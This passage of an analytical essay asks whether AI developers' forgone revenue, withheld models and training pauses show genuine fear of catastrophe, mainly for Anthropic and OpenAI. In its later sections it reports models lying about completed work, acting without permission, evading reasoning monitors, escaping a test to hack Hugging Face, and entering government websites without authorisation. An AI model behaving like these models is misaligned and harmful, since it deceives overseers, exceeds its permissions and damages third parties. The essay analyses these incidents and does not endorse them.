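An obvious complaint is that the argument suits the people making it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and was preparing to sell shares by citing a potential market of $30 trillion. This is a reason to distrust the numbers, particularly the 20-point gap between the developer's odds and its rivals', though it doesn't make the argument false. That gap is a company's opinion of its own competence and character. Two companies could each sincerely give themselves 80% and the other 60%. Both would build, although both would prefer a joint stop, and at least one would be wrong. Vitalik makes a similar point about Alexander's plan. He thinks it amounts in practice to the same thing as a much more jingoistic plan from an American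 tech entrepreneur. Both plans rest on the argument that AI is dangerous and "we are the good guys", so we should accelerate.

*Mikhail Samin's Shortform* asks whether there is any difference between being killed by OpenAI's AI and by Anthropic's. There is none once the catastrophe happens, but the argument for building is that one company is less likely to cause it. Samin's objection is stronger if the companies are about equally dangerous. If their chances of causing a catastrophe differ by two percentage points instead of 20, the threshold in the example falls from 57% to about 6%.

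Joining a race can also make it faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore inducing others to race to superintelligence as well as to better practices. That is a poor trade if even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate, as he thinks they are. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 65% if a company stays out and its rivals take their time. If it joins, everyone hurries, and the chance is 80% if it finishes first and 55% if it doesn't. Joining then helps only if the company has more than a 40% chance of finishing first. The comparison between 80% and 60% leaves out this acceleration because it assumes the company is already in the race.

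Other critics think that no such calculation could justify building. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone. Pace imagines Mexican citizens who learn that drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government. The citizens arm themselves to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had defeated the cartels should reward this second militia or arrest it too. Arresting the citizens might well be right even if their fear of the cartels was entirely sincere. Critics of this kind can condemn what the developer does without doubting its belief.

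The argument fits almost any conduct, which is the most serious complaint against it for an outsider trying to learn what a developer believes. A company can use it to explain why it must catch up, why it must protect its lead, or why its rivals prevent it from slowing down more than a little. Häggström objects that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones, but has committed Anthropic to only 14 days unless competitors have to do the same. A worried developer with the numbers in the example might well behave like this, but so might an unworried one that wanted credit for caution.

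People who aren't very worried can use the argument too. In *Three Points on AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that developers need a lead to take costly precautions and that trailing companies would catch up if the leaders paused, but also sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. A developer's use of this argument to justify building is therefore cheap talk, even if the argument is correct.

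### What would count against it

The argument depends on rivals being close, so a developer with a secure lead can't rely on it. Suppose the nearest rival is two years behind, and six months of safety work would raise the developer's odds from 80% to 85%. The 60% no longer matters, because the developer would still finish first. A developer that refused to do this work would have to be very impatient for the revenue or benefits, or not believe in the 20% risk.

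In practice leads are shorter. Amodei, explaining Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, says that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Leads of that size leave room for short unilateral pauses but not a long one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

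Refusing a verifiable joint pause would be stronger evidence. A developer with the numbers in the example should accept one, because 95% is better than 80%. In *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (December 7, 2026), Betz reported that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. This is what the argument predicts, but supporting a pause that nobody has offered requires no sacrifice. His position is also somewhat at odds with his statement a week earlier that pausing was undesirable, since two of his three reasons had nothing to do with China. If Anthropic refused a real offer, it could no longer say that its rivals had left it no choice, though it could still say that it distrusted the inspectors or that the benefits were too great to postpone.

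A developer that builds only because of its rivals should also be trying to make a joint stop more likely, for instance by supporting rules that bind everyone. Samin alleges that Anthropic has instead lobbied against regulation. If so, the lobbying would be better evidence against Anthropic's stated reasoning than the fact that it trains models, because regulating every company would not put Anthropic behind its rivals. Amodei's November essay counts in favor of that reasoning, since it proposes a law to limit the pace of the whole industry. His promise to stop if he no longer believed in safe AI is harder to test, because he doesn't say there what evidence would change his mind.

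Continued building is evidence against some combinations of beliefs and values. A developer is unlikely to keep building if it thinks disaster is almost certain whoever builds, sees some chance that others would follow it in stopping, and cares more about preventing the disaster than about money or benefits. But a developer may build whether it privately puts the risk at 1% or 20%. Suppose 90% of worried developers and 99% of unworried ones would keep building in the present race. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that a developer was worried should lower that only to about 48% on seeing it build, but raise it to about 91% if it stopped alone.

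## Giving up revenue

No leading AI developer has stopped developing AI for good, but Anthropic has turned away paying customers. It barred Chinese-owned companies from its services in September 2025 and lost its business with the Pentagon in early 2026 after refusing the military's terms. Amodei claims that "at many points" the company has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic's leaders fear a catastrophe only if leaders without that fear would have kept the money.

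### Measuring the loss

Forgone revenue is money a company would have earned but didn't. Unlike spending, such as what OpenAI spends on computing power to monitor its models, it never appears in the accounts. It also differs from postponed sales, because a company that holds back a finished model may sell it to the same customers later, while one that refuses a customer outright doesn't expect to receive the money.

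Outsiders can observe only what the company did earn. The baseline, what it would have earned, is a guess, and a particularly rough one for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Big Technology put Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $1.4 billion in March 2025 and nearly $4.5 billion that July. By the end of July 2026 it had passed $65 billion, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. A loss of $250 million a year looks very different against each of these figures:

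| Date | Annualized revenue | $250 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $1.4bn | 17.9% |
| May 2025 | $3bn | 8.3% |
| July 2025 | $4.5bn | 5.6% |
| July 2026 | $65bn | 0.4% |

It is fairest to compare the loss with the company's revenue when its leaders made the choice, because that is what they were risking. Someone who first hears of the loss in 2026 may dismiss a sum that was large for the company a year earlier.

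The baseline also depends on what the refused customers would have done if Anthropic had not refused them. If they had kept providing 5.6% of revenue as Anthropic grew, they would have been paying about $3.6 billion a year by July 2026. If they would have switched to a Chinese model within months anyway, Anthropic gave up very little revenue.

Forgone revenue usually overstates the sacrifice, because serving customers costs money. A company that turns away $250 million in sales might lose only $50 million in profit. If it is short of chips and has other customers waiting, it might lose nothing.

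### The ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic's terms already barred use of its models in China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where Anthropic doesn't sell. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, listed ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the firms that could be affected.

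According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. If that means $200–300 million a year, it was roughly 4–7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue that summer, but Semafor's account doesn't give the period the figure covers. The figure also comes only from Anthropic, which could have gained from a high number by looking principled or from a low one by reassuring investors, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Still, the executive had an estimate ready when the ban was announced, which suggests that Anthropic knew roughly what it was giving up.

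Anthropic also benefited from the block. It warned in its announcement that Chinese companies could use its models for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, and then compete with American firms. Blocking them therefore protects Anthropic's own products. It also supports Anthropic's lobbying for strong export controls on China, which would have been awkward to continue while selling to ByteDance. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Amodei had publicly advocated technological sanctions.

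The ban could in principle separate worried developers from unworried ones. The two developers in the delay example put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 1%, and each would lose $100 billion if it happened. Suppose a ban costs $250 million and its only benefit is making catastrophe less likely. The worried developer would impose it if it removed 1.25% of the risk, while the unworried one would need it to remove 25%. Few people would expect a sales ban to remove a quarter of the risk, so a developer that imposed one would probably be worried.

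However, this result does not hold if the ban has other benefits. If protection from distillation and the gain in political goodwill were together worth $300 million, both developers would impose the ban even if it did nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic's announcement of the ban discusses military and intelligence uses of AI and American competitiveness, but never mentions a global catastrophe. Amodei may well see a connection, since he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But someone who saw AI as an ordinary military technology, with little or no risk of global catastrophe, could have imposed the same ban for the same published reasons. The ban is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's private beliefs about catastrophic risk, though it is good evidence of what the company thinks about China.

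### The Pentagon contract

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) that criticizes the company. The two sides fell out in February 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei refused to back down.

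On February 27, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He wrote that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk.’* (2026). The government normally reserves this authority for foreign adversaries, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) pointed out. When the formal notice arrived in March, Anthropic said the designation covered only work on defense contracts. Fortune (2026) reported that most legal experts also thought the law didn't support Hegseth's broader ban.

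The estimates of the damage come from Anthropic's own executives, in filings for the lawsuit it brought on March 9. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, who estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue was at risk from Pentagon work alone. Rao thought the government's actions could cost "multiple billions" across the whole business, after allowing for the chance that each customer would interpret Hegseth's ban in the broadest way. Anthropic had a reason to make these forecasts large, since it was asking the judge to act quickly.

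Later results can't show whether the forecasts were right. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, as 刘 reported, and $16.8 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At the second-quarter rate, it took in the value of the whole Pentagon contract in less than two days. But sales were already surging before the dispute, and Anthropic might have earned several billion more without it. Some customers may also have come because of the dispute. Their payments are included in the revenue outsiders see, so comparing that revenue with even a perfect estimate of what Anthropic would have earned without the dispute would give the loss minus some of the reputational reward.

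The courts have since split. In August a California judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule, so the Pentagon can keep removing Anthropic's models from its systems and barring them from defense work.

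Anthropic must have foreseen losing the contract. It also had some warning that it could lose other business, because Amodei said publicly on February 26 that the Pentagon was threatening the designation, but it could not be certain that the Pentagon would follow through. If Anthropic's leaders saw a one-in-five chance of losing $3 billion, the refusal had an expected cost of $600 million on top of the contract. Judgments about what they believed should use that expected cost, even if the eventual loss was much larger or smaller. The Pentagon imposed the multibillion-dollar loss as a punishment, and Anthropic sued to get the wider business back rather than accept the loss as a consequence of its position.

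The refusal won Anthropic some admirers. According to S&P Global, dozens of researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a court brief in their personal capacities, warning that the designation set a dangerous precedent. Anthropic would like to hire such people. Microsoft also filed a brief, but it addressed the cost to contractors of complying, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's reputation.

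Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile by The Information, describes complaints from some of Anthropic's investors that Amodei wouldn't listen even to experienced technology executives about serious threats to the company, including the clash with the Pentagon. One investor said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. Investors lose money when the company does, so their complaints are some of the better evidence that the refusal was expensive and that the praise for it didn't obviously make up for the expense.

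A developer can refuse revenue for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. A civil libertarian who thinks AI will never do more than routine clerical work still has good reason to oppose its use for mass surveillance. Someone might also object to autonomous weapons because current models make mistakes, or because they believe machines shouldn't decide whom to kill. And a developer that greatly feared catastrophe might have signed the contract for the same reason it builds AI, which is that it expects a less careful company to take its place otherwise.

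Anthropic wasn't refusing all military work. The military was reportedly using Anthropic's model, Claude, to help process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran. An opinion piece in Fortune argues that the uses Anthropic wanted to prohibit were already illegal, and that the company was really claiming a veto over military operations. If so, the dispute was mostly about who decides how the military uses Claude.

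An observer might think that 60% of worried developers and 50% of unworried ones would have refused in Anthropic's position. If the observer started at even odds, the refusal would raise their probability that Anthropic is worried to only about 55%. Those percentages are guesses, but a wide gap between them would be hard to justify because the disputed uses have so little to do with global catastrophe.

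Outsiders might learn more from Anthropic's restrictions on biology. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei says that the company put very strong biological safeguards on its models after worrying test results and possible attempts to misuse the models for bioweapons. Strict filters presumably lead some legitimate biologists to take their business elsewhere, so the company gives up revenue to prevent something that could itself be a catastrophe. To judge the size of the sacrifice, outsiders would need to know how many paying customers the filters drove away. They would also need to rule out fear of lawsuits as the motive.

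### The sacrifices that companies mention

Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed nine things that seemed at odds with Anthropic's claims to be cautious. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a new safety policy that dropped the old unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei countered with actions from the past year that he considered good for safety and very costly commercially. He believed these far outweighed the items on Calvin's list.

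The Pentagon dispute, the Chinese ban and the biological safeguards on Amodei's list count as forgone revenue, but other items don't. Supporting California's SB 53 put political goodwill at risk, and contributing 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund was a gift. Mowshowitz accepts that the items on the list were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. If Anthropic had no real alternative in those cases, it didn't give up anything it could have kept.

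Amodei dismissed the computing deals and some of Calvin's other items as ordinary business. That may be fair, but it also shows how accepted offers go unrecorded. A company that turns down a large contract on principle can publicize the refusal, but nobody writes about a contract that a company accepted despite some doubts, because it looks like any other sale.

Anthropic did accept money from the Gulf. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, contrasts the company's wish to keep AI away from repressive regimes with Abu Dhabi's stake in it. The two are compatible, because the 2025 ban applies to customers that an authoritarian government might control, while a minority shareholder doesn't control Anthropic. But the investment shows that Anthropic's objection to authoritarian governments has limits when it needs capital. Z Finance similarly describes Amodei as publicly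 wary of Donald Trump and Elon Musk, but eventually willing to deal with both camps.

A company could build an impressive record of sacrifice by refusing small offers and accepting large ones. Each refusal would mean a real loss of revenue, but an observer who heard only about the refusals would badly overestimate how much revenue the company was willing to give up.

The effect of this selection can be large. Suppose a company receives 20 lucrative offers that conflict with its stated concerns. A worried company refuses each offer with 60% probability, and an unworried one with 20% probability, perhaps because some offers would hurt its image. An outsider initially thinks the two types are equally likely.

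If the outsider picks three offers at random and finds that the company refused them all, this is strong evidence that the company is worried. A worried company would refuse all three with probability 0.6³ = 21.6% and an unworried one with probability 0.2³ = 0.8%, so the probability that it is worried rises from 50% to about 96%.

If the company picks which three to show, seeing the same three refusals should raise the probability that it is worried only to about 56%. A worried company will almost certainly have three refusals to choose from, but an unworried one refuses four of the 20 on average and has a 79% chance of having at least three.

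Outsiders can't sample a company's offers at random, but they can use sources the company doesn't control. Critics such as Calvin and reporters such as Biddle have as much reason to look for money Anthropic accepted as Anthropic has to advertise the money it refused, so their lists are also selective, in the opposite direction. Legal filings are harder to slant because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

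Anthropic's prospectus gives a rather different impression from Amodei's list. It warns investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That same month, Amodei was telling safety advocates how much Anthropic had sacrificed. Both accounts could be accurate, but each emphasizes what its audience would like to hear.

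## Withholding or restricting a finished model

Anthropic gave up a few percent of its sales by banning Chinese-owned companies. A developer that holds back a finished model gives up all sales of it, after already paying to train it. Developers do this in three ways. In a withheld release, nobody outside the company gets the model. In a staged release, the developer releases the model in steps, perhaps starting with a smaller version or a few testers. In a restricted release, the developer allows only certain customers or uses.

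### What holding back costs, and what it leaves alone

Withholding a new model costs a company less than the model's total sales, because customers can keep buying the old one. If a company takes in $1 billion a month and a new model would raise that to $1.2 billion, a two-month delay costs it $400 million. It may lose more later, since some users will move to a rival's better model and stay there. Models also go out of date quickly. If a new model would have been the best on the market for ten weeks, a seven-week delay uses up most of the time when the company could have charged the most for it.

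A developer can keep using a model that it withholds from customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, and withholding a model affects only the last. Employees can still use the model to write code and run experiments, and the company can train its successor. Chips that would have served customers also become available for that work.

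Withholding a model from the public while using it heavily in-house is better evidence that a developer fears misuse than that it fears an AI takeover. Withholding removes much of the risk that criminals will misuse the model, but much less of the risk that the developer will lose control of it, because the model can still run on the company's own systems. In the terms of the earlier delay example, r (the fraction of the risk that the delay removes) is large for misuse and small for loss of control.

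### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, that it considered too dangerous to release in full. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. The company released the model in stages over the rest of the year, according to the 2026 blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The plan came from OpenAI's policy team under Jack Clark, while Amodei led the researchers who had built the model.

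OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so the staged release of GPT-2 cost it almost no revenue. The main risk was irritating other researchers, who couldn't check OpenAI's results without the model. With so little to lose, a developer that thought GPT-2 was harmless could have done the same for publicity, or to set a precedent for stronger models later.

Clark co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In June 2026 he co-wrote a report arguing that the world should preserve the option to slow AI down, three days after Anthropic confirmed that it had filed to go public. The blog post calls the timing awkward but doesn't present Clark as cynical. Clark has given similar warnings at two companies over seven years, which is better evidence of his beliefs than the staged release is of OpenAI's.

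Anthropic gave up more with its own first delay, at least in hindsight. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, because it wasn't sure of the model's safety properties or whether it wanted to start a race. Any careful firm might worry about a new product's safety, but it would be odd for a company that saw no danger in a race to worry about starting one. The worry about a race would therefore reveal more about Anthropic's beliefs, if outsiders could confirm that the company had it at the time.

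Amodei thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences", since Anthropic arguably could have had ChatGPT's success. But nobody knew in 2022 how large that success would be, and even OpenAI expected ChatGPT to attract little notice. If Anthropic's leaders saw a 2% chance that launching first would be worth $10 billion, the delay had an expected cost of $200 million. Anthropic was a young company and might have needed some of those months anyway to find computing power and build a product.

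Few people had heard of the model, so Anthropic could expect little immediate credit for holding it back. This makes the delay more informative than a publicized one. Anthropic has since received some credit for it, and when Amodei's interviewer asked for proof that the company's mission wasn't marketing, Amodei gave the delay as one example. The launch of ChatGPT started the race anyway, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

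### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to selected partners that maintain important software, on terms that allowed only cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the model's hacking skills. In tests, Mythos had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first.

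Anthropic's own staff had been using the model for six weeks. Before giving them wide access on February 24, the company spent 24 hours checking whether an early version might damage its internal systems. It had never arranged such a review before. The company sacrificed almost nothing by waiting a day, but the review shows some concern about how the model itself might behave, apart from what criminals might do with it.

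Anthropic noted in the card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on catastrophic risk, did not require the restriction. In one way this makes the restriction better evidence of what the leaders believed, because a company that wasn't worried might still have followed a requirement to avoid being caught breaking its word.

However, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It rated the overall risk from misaligned models "very low, but higher than for previous models", and thought that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos to everyone. But it warned that its current methods could easily fail to prevent catastrophic actions by much more advanced systems. The restriction seems to have been a response to the danger of widespread hacking, which a developer could have feared even if it put the chance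 of global catastrophe at 1%.

A rival explanation is that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to offer Mythos to everyone. The evidence is circumstantial. Anthropic's sales were growing extremely fast that spring, and its best models are expensive to use. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's GPT-6.2, cites independent tests in which the average task cost $26.54 on Claude Fable 5.2, a later Anthropic model, and $4 on GPT-6.2 Astra. High prices are consistent with Anthropic's top models needing a lot of computing power, but they don't prove that chips were scarce in April.

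A chip shortage would make it cheaper to withhold a model. Suppose a chip earns $3 an hour serving an older model and would earn $4 serving Mythos. If every chip is busy, withholding Mythos costs $1 an hour for each chip that would have switched. If the chips would sit idle without Mythos, withholding it costs $4 an hour for each chip, minus the electricity saved.

The terms of access are easier to explain by the danger of hacking than by a shortage of chips. A company that was only short of chips could have raised the price and sold Mythos to anyone who would pay, for any purpose. Anthropic instead chose partners based on the software they maintained and told them what they could use the model for. A shortage might help explain why it admitted only about forty companies, but not why it chose those companies. Both explanations could be true, since a company that fears hacking will find it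 easier to restrict access when it has few chips to spare. Outsiders can be fairly confident that Anthropic took the danger seriously, but much less confident that it gave up a lot of money.

An unauthorized group got around the restriction on Mythos on the day of the announcement by using a contractor's access, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic published a system card for another model, Claude Fable, which it restricted in a different way. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* explains that Anthropic planned to detect when people were using Fable to develop frontier language models and make its answers worse without telling them. After a public outcry, Anthropic began visibly passing such requests to another of its models, Opus 4.8. A developer might well restrict this use either because it feared rapid AI progress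 or because it wanted to hold back its competitors.

### When danger is good advertising

Calling a model too dangerous to release advertises its capability, much as extinction warnings advertise AI as a whole. Customers and investors will pay for capability whether or not they believe the developer is worried. A developer that isn't worried might therefore restrict a powerful model for the publicity.

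Rough numbers for Mythos show how easily this could happen. If a general release would have raised Anthropic's sales by 20% for the nine weeks before the Fable card, the restriction cost about $1.6 billion at the company's second-quarter rate. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in late May, so a 0.17% rise in its value from the publicity would have offset that cost for its owners. If the publicity raised the value by 0.5%, or $4.8 billion, the owners had a net gain of about $3.2 billion, and a developer with no fear of the model would also have restricted it.

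*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* mentions an analysis arguing that Anthropic framed its warning about Mythos to lift its valuation before the share sale. It doesn't endorse the analysis, because "intentions are the one thing a timeline cannot show you". Nobody can tell from the valuation whether the analysis is right. The valuation had risen from $380 billion in February, but Anthropic's sales also rose steeply in those months.

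Another reward for withholding a model is being thought responsible. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication on AI governance, repeats the explanation that the model was withheld because it was dangerous, and offers no other. It describes a company that concluded broad release would not be responsible. Such coverage is useful to a company that sells to banks and hospitals.

Giving forty companies access to Mythos made it harder for Anthropic to exaggerate what the model could do, since they would soon notice if it couldn't find bugs. But the companies had no way of testing whether Anthropic was afraid, so their access didn't make that fear more credible.

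### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, announcing on September 28, 2026 that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two respects: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

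In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) expected people to call the announcement a stunt to excite investors and the public, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI was also about to hold its annual developer conference, where a new flagship model would have been welcome. Saying that a model deceives people is a much worse advertisement than saying it is too good at hacking.

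The delay was fairly short, though, and OpenAI had other new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It also planned to build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1, so it didn't waste everything it had spent on training.

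By October 26, OpenAI had a version of GPT-6.2 Astra ready for outside testers, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra, the same day, so it hadn't abandoned the 6.1 series altogether. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new flagship than they would have if OpenAI had released one in October as planned.

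OpenAI remained close to the front. 极客公园 reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on an independent index, second to Claude Fable 5.2's 65, and cost 20% less than its predecessor. Early reviews were poor, and within minutes of the launch one well-known entrepreneur called it basically unusable. If customers left, outsiders would struggle to tell how many did so because of the delay and how many because they disliked the new model.

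A company unworried about catastrophic risk could have cancelled GPT-6.1 because it was a bad product. Businesses don't want to pay for a coding assistant that lies about whether it has done the work. OpenAI also had political reasons to avoid another embarrassment. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and a week after OpenAI had paused some training. The company had recently disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization.

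OpenAI also kept selling GPT-6 Astra. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A company frightened by this behavior in GPT-6.1 might have restricted GPT-6 Astra too.

The replacement was also not clearly safer than the model already on sale. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. Mowshowitz already considered GPT-6 Astra fairly misaligned, and expects such tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them.

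OpenAI seems to have compared a new model's safety with the last one's rather than judging it in absolute terms. A company protecting its reputation might use the same standard. The cancellation is somewhat better evidence of worry than the Mythos restriction, because OpenAI had less to gain from explaining it. But the worry could have been about customers, lawsuits or regulators as well as catastrophe.

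### Records that would separate the explanations

Dated records of internal decisions would show whether concern about danger or a shortage of chips came first. Danger is the likelier explanation if Anthropic was planning a general launch of Mythos in early March and dropped it after seeing the hacking results, and the shortage is likelier if its chip supply forecasts in January had already ruled out a general launch. Part of this record is public for GPT-6.1. OpenAI had a launch date and gave it up after its researchers raised concerns.

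Records of idle computing capacity would show how much a company sacrificed. They would be more useful if they also showed what the company did with the chips it had set aside for customers. If the company used them all to train a more powerful successor, it would not seem very worried about the successor's risks.

Published test failures are better evidence than general expressions of concern, because outsiders can try to reproduce them. They are also embarrassing, so a company has less reason to invent them. OpenAI gave unusually full details after delaying parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks in the summer of 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) said that the model had crossed the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person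 guiding each step.

OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI planted targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time and Astra never did. These results mostly explain why OpenAI felt ready to release Astra. Outsiders would need the scores from when OpenAI was still holding the model back to learn why it had waited.

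SecureBio, an outside organization, documented a failure in an early version of GPT-6.2, along with the fix and the dates. With some of the safeguards switched off, that version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which sent back a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the failure alone might not have delayed the release.

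A developer could also say in advance what would have to change before it released the model. Outsiders could then check whether the release followed the promised improvement or something else, such as a delivery of chips or a rival's launch. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities first and then widen access for defensive work, but OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

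OpenAI could have promised that GPT-6.1's replacement would deceive users no more often than GPT-6 Astra did. It would then have had to explain, before releasing GPT-6.2, whether leaving known obstacles out of a report counts as deception.

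## Pausing the training of new models

A developer that withholds a finished model can still use it to build the next one. Pausing training delays the next model, so the developer loses some of its lead over rivals. Language models are trained in two main ways. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as fixing software, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. OpenAI halted RL on its best models twice in 2026, and Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model.

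### Lead time as a cost

Suppose a developer always releases a new model ten weeks before its nearest rival catches up, and each week of that lead earns it an extra $100 million. If it withholds one finished model for six weeks but uses it in-house, it loses $600 million once, and the successor arrives on schedule. If it pauses training for six weeks, the next model is six weeks late, and so is every later one unless the developer makes up the time. Its lead shrinks from ten weeks to four, which costs it $600 million per generation of models, or $2.4 billion over four generations.

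That is probably near the top of the range, because researchers keep working during a pause and some of what they learn will shorten the next training run. A developer also loses less of its lead if rivals are slowing down too.

Withholding a model mostly guards against misuse by outsiders, while a training pause also delays the point at which the developer might lose control of a more powerful model running on its own computers. The delay reduces the danger only if the developer uses it to improve its safeguards, so an observer would want to know what the company did during the pause as well as how long it lasted.

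### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had picked it as a likely source of material for completing the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the models also hacked four other services.

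OpenAI described its response to the hack in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026). It immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided job by job what could restart. It later paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. At publication, its largest planned RL run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, the model it would release in September as GPT-6 Astra. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

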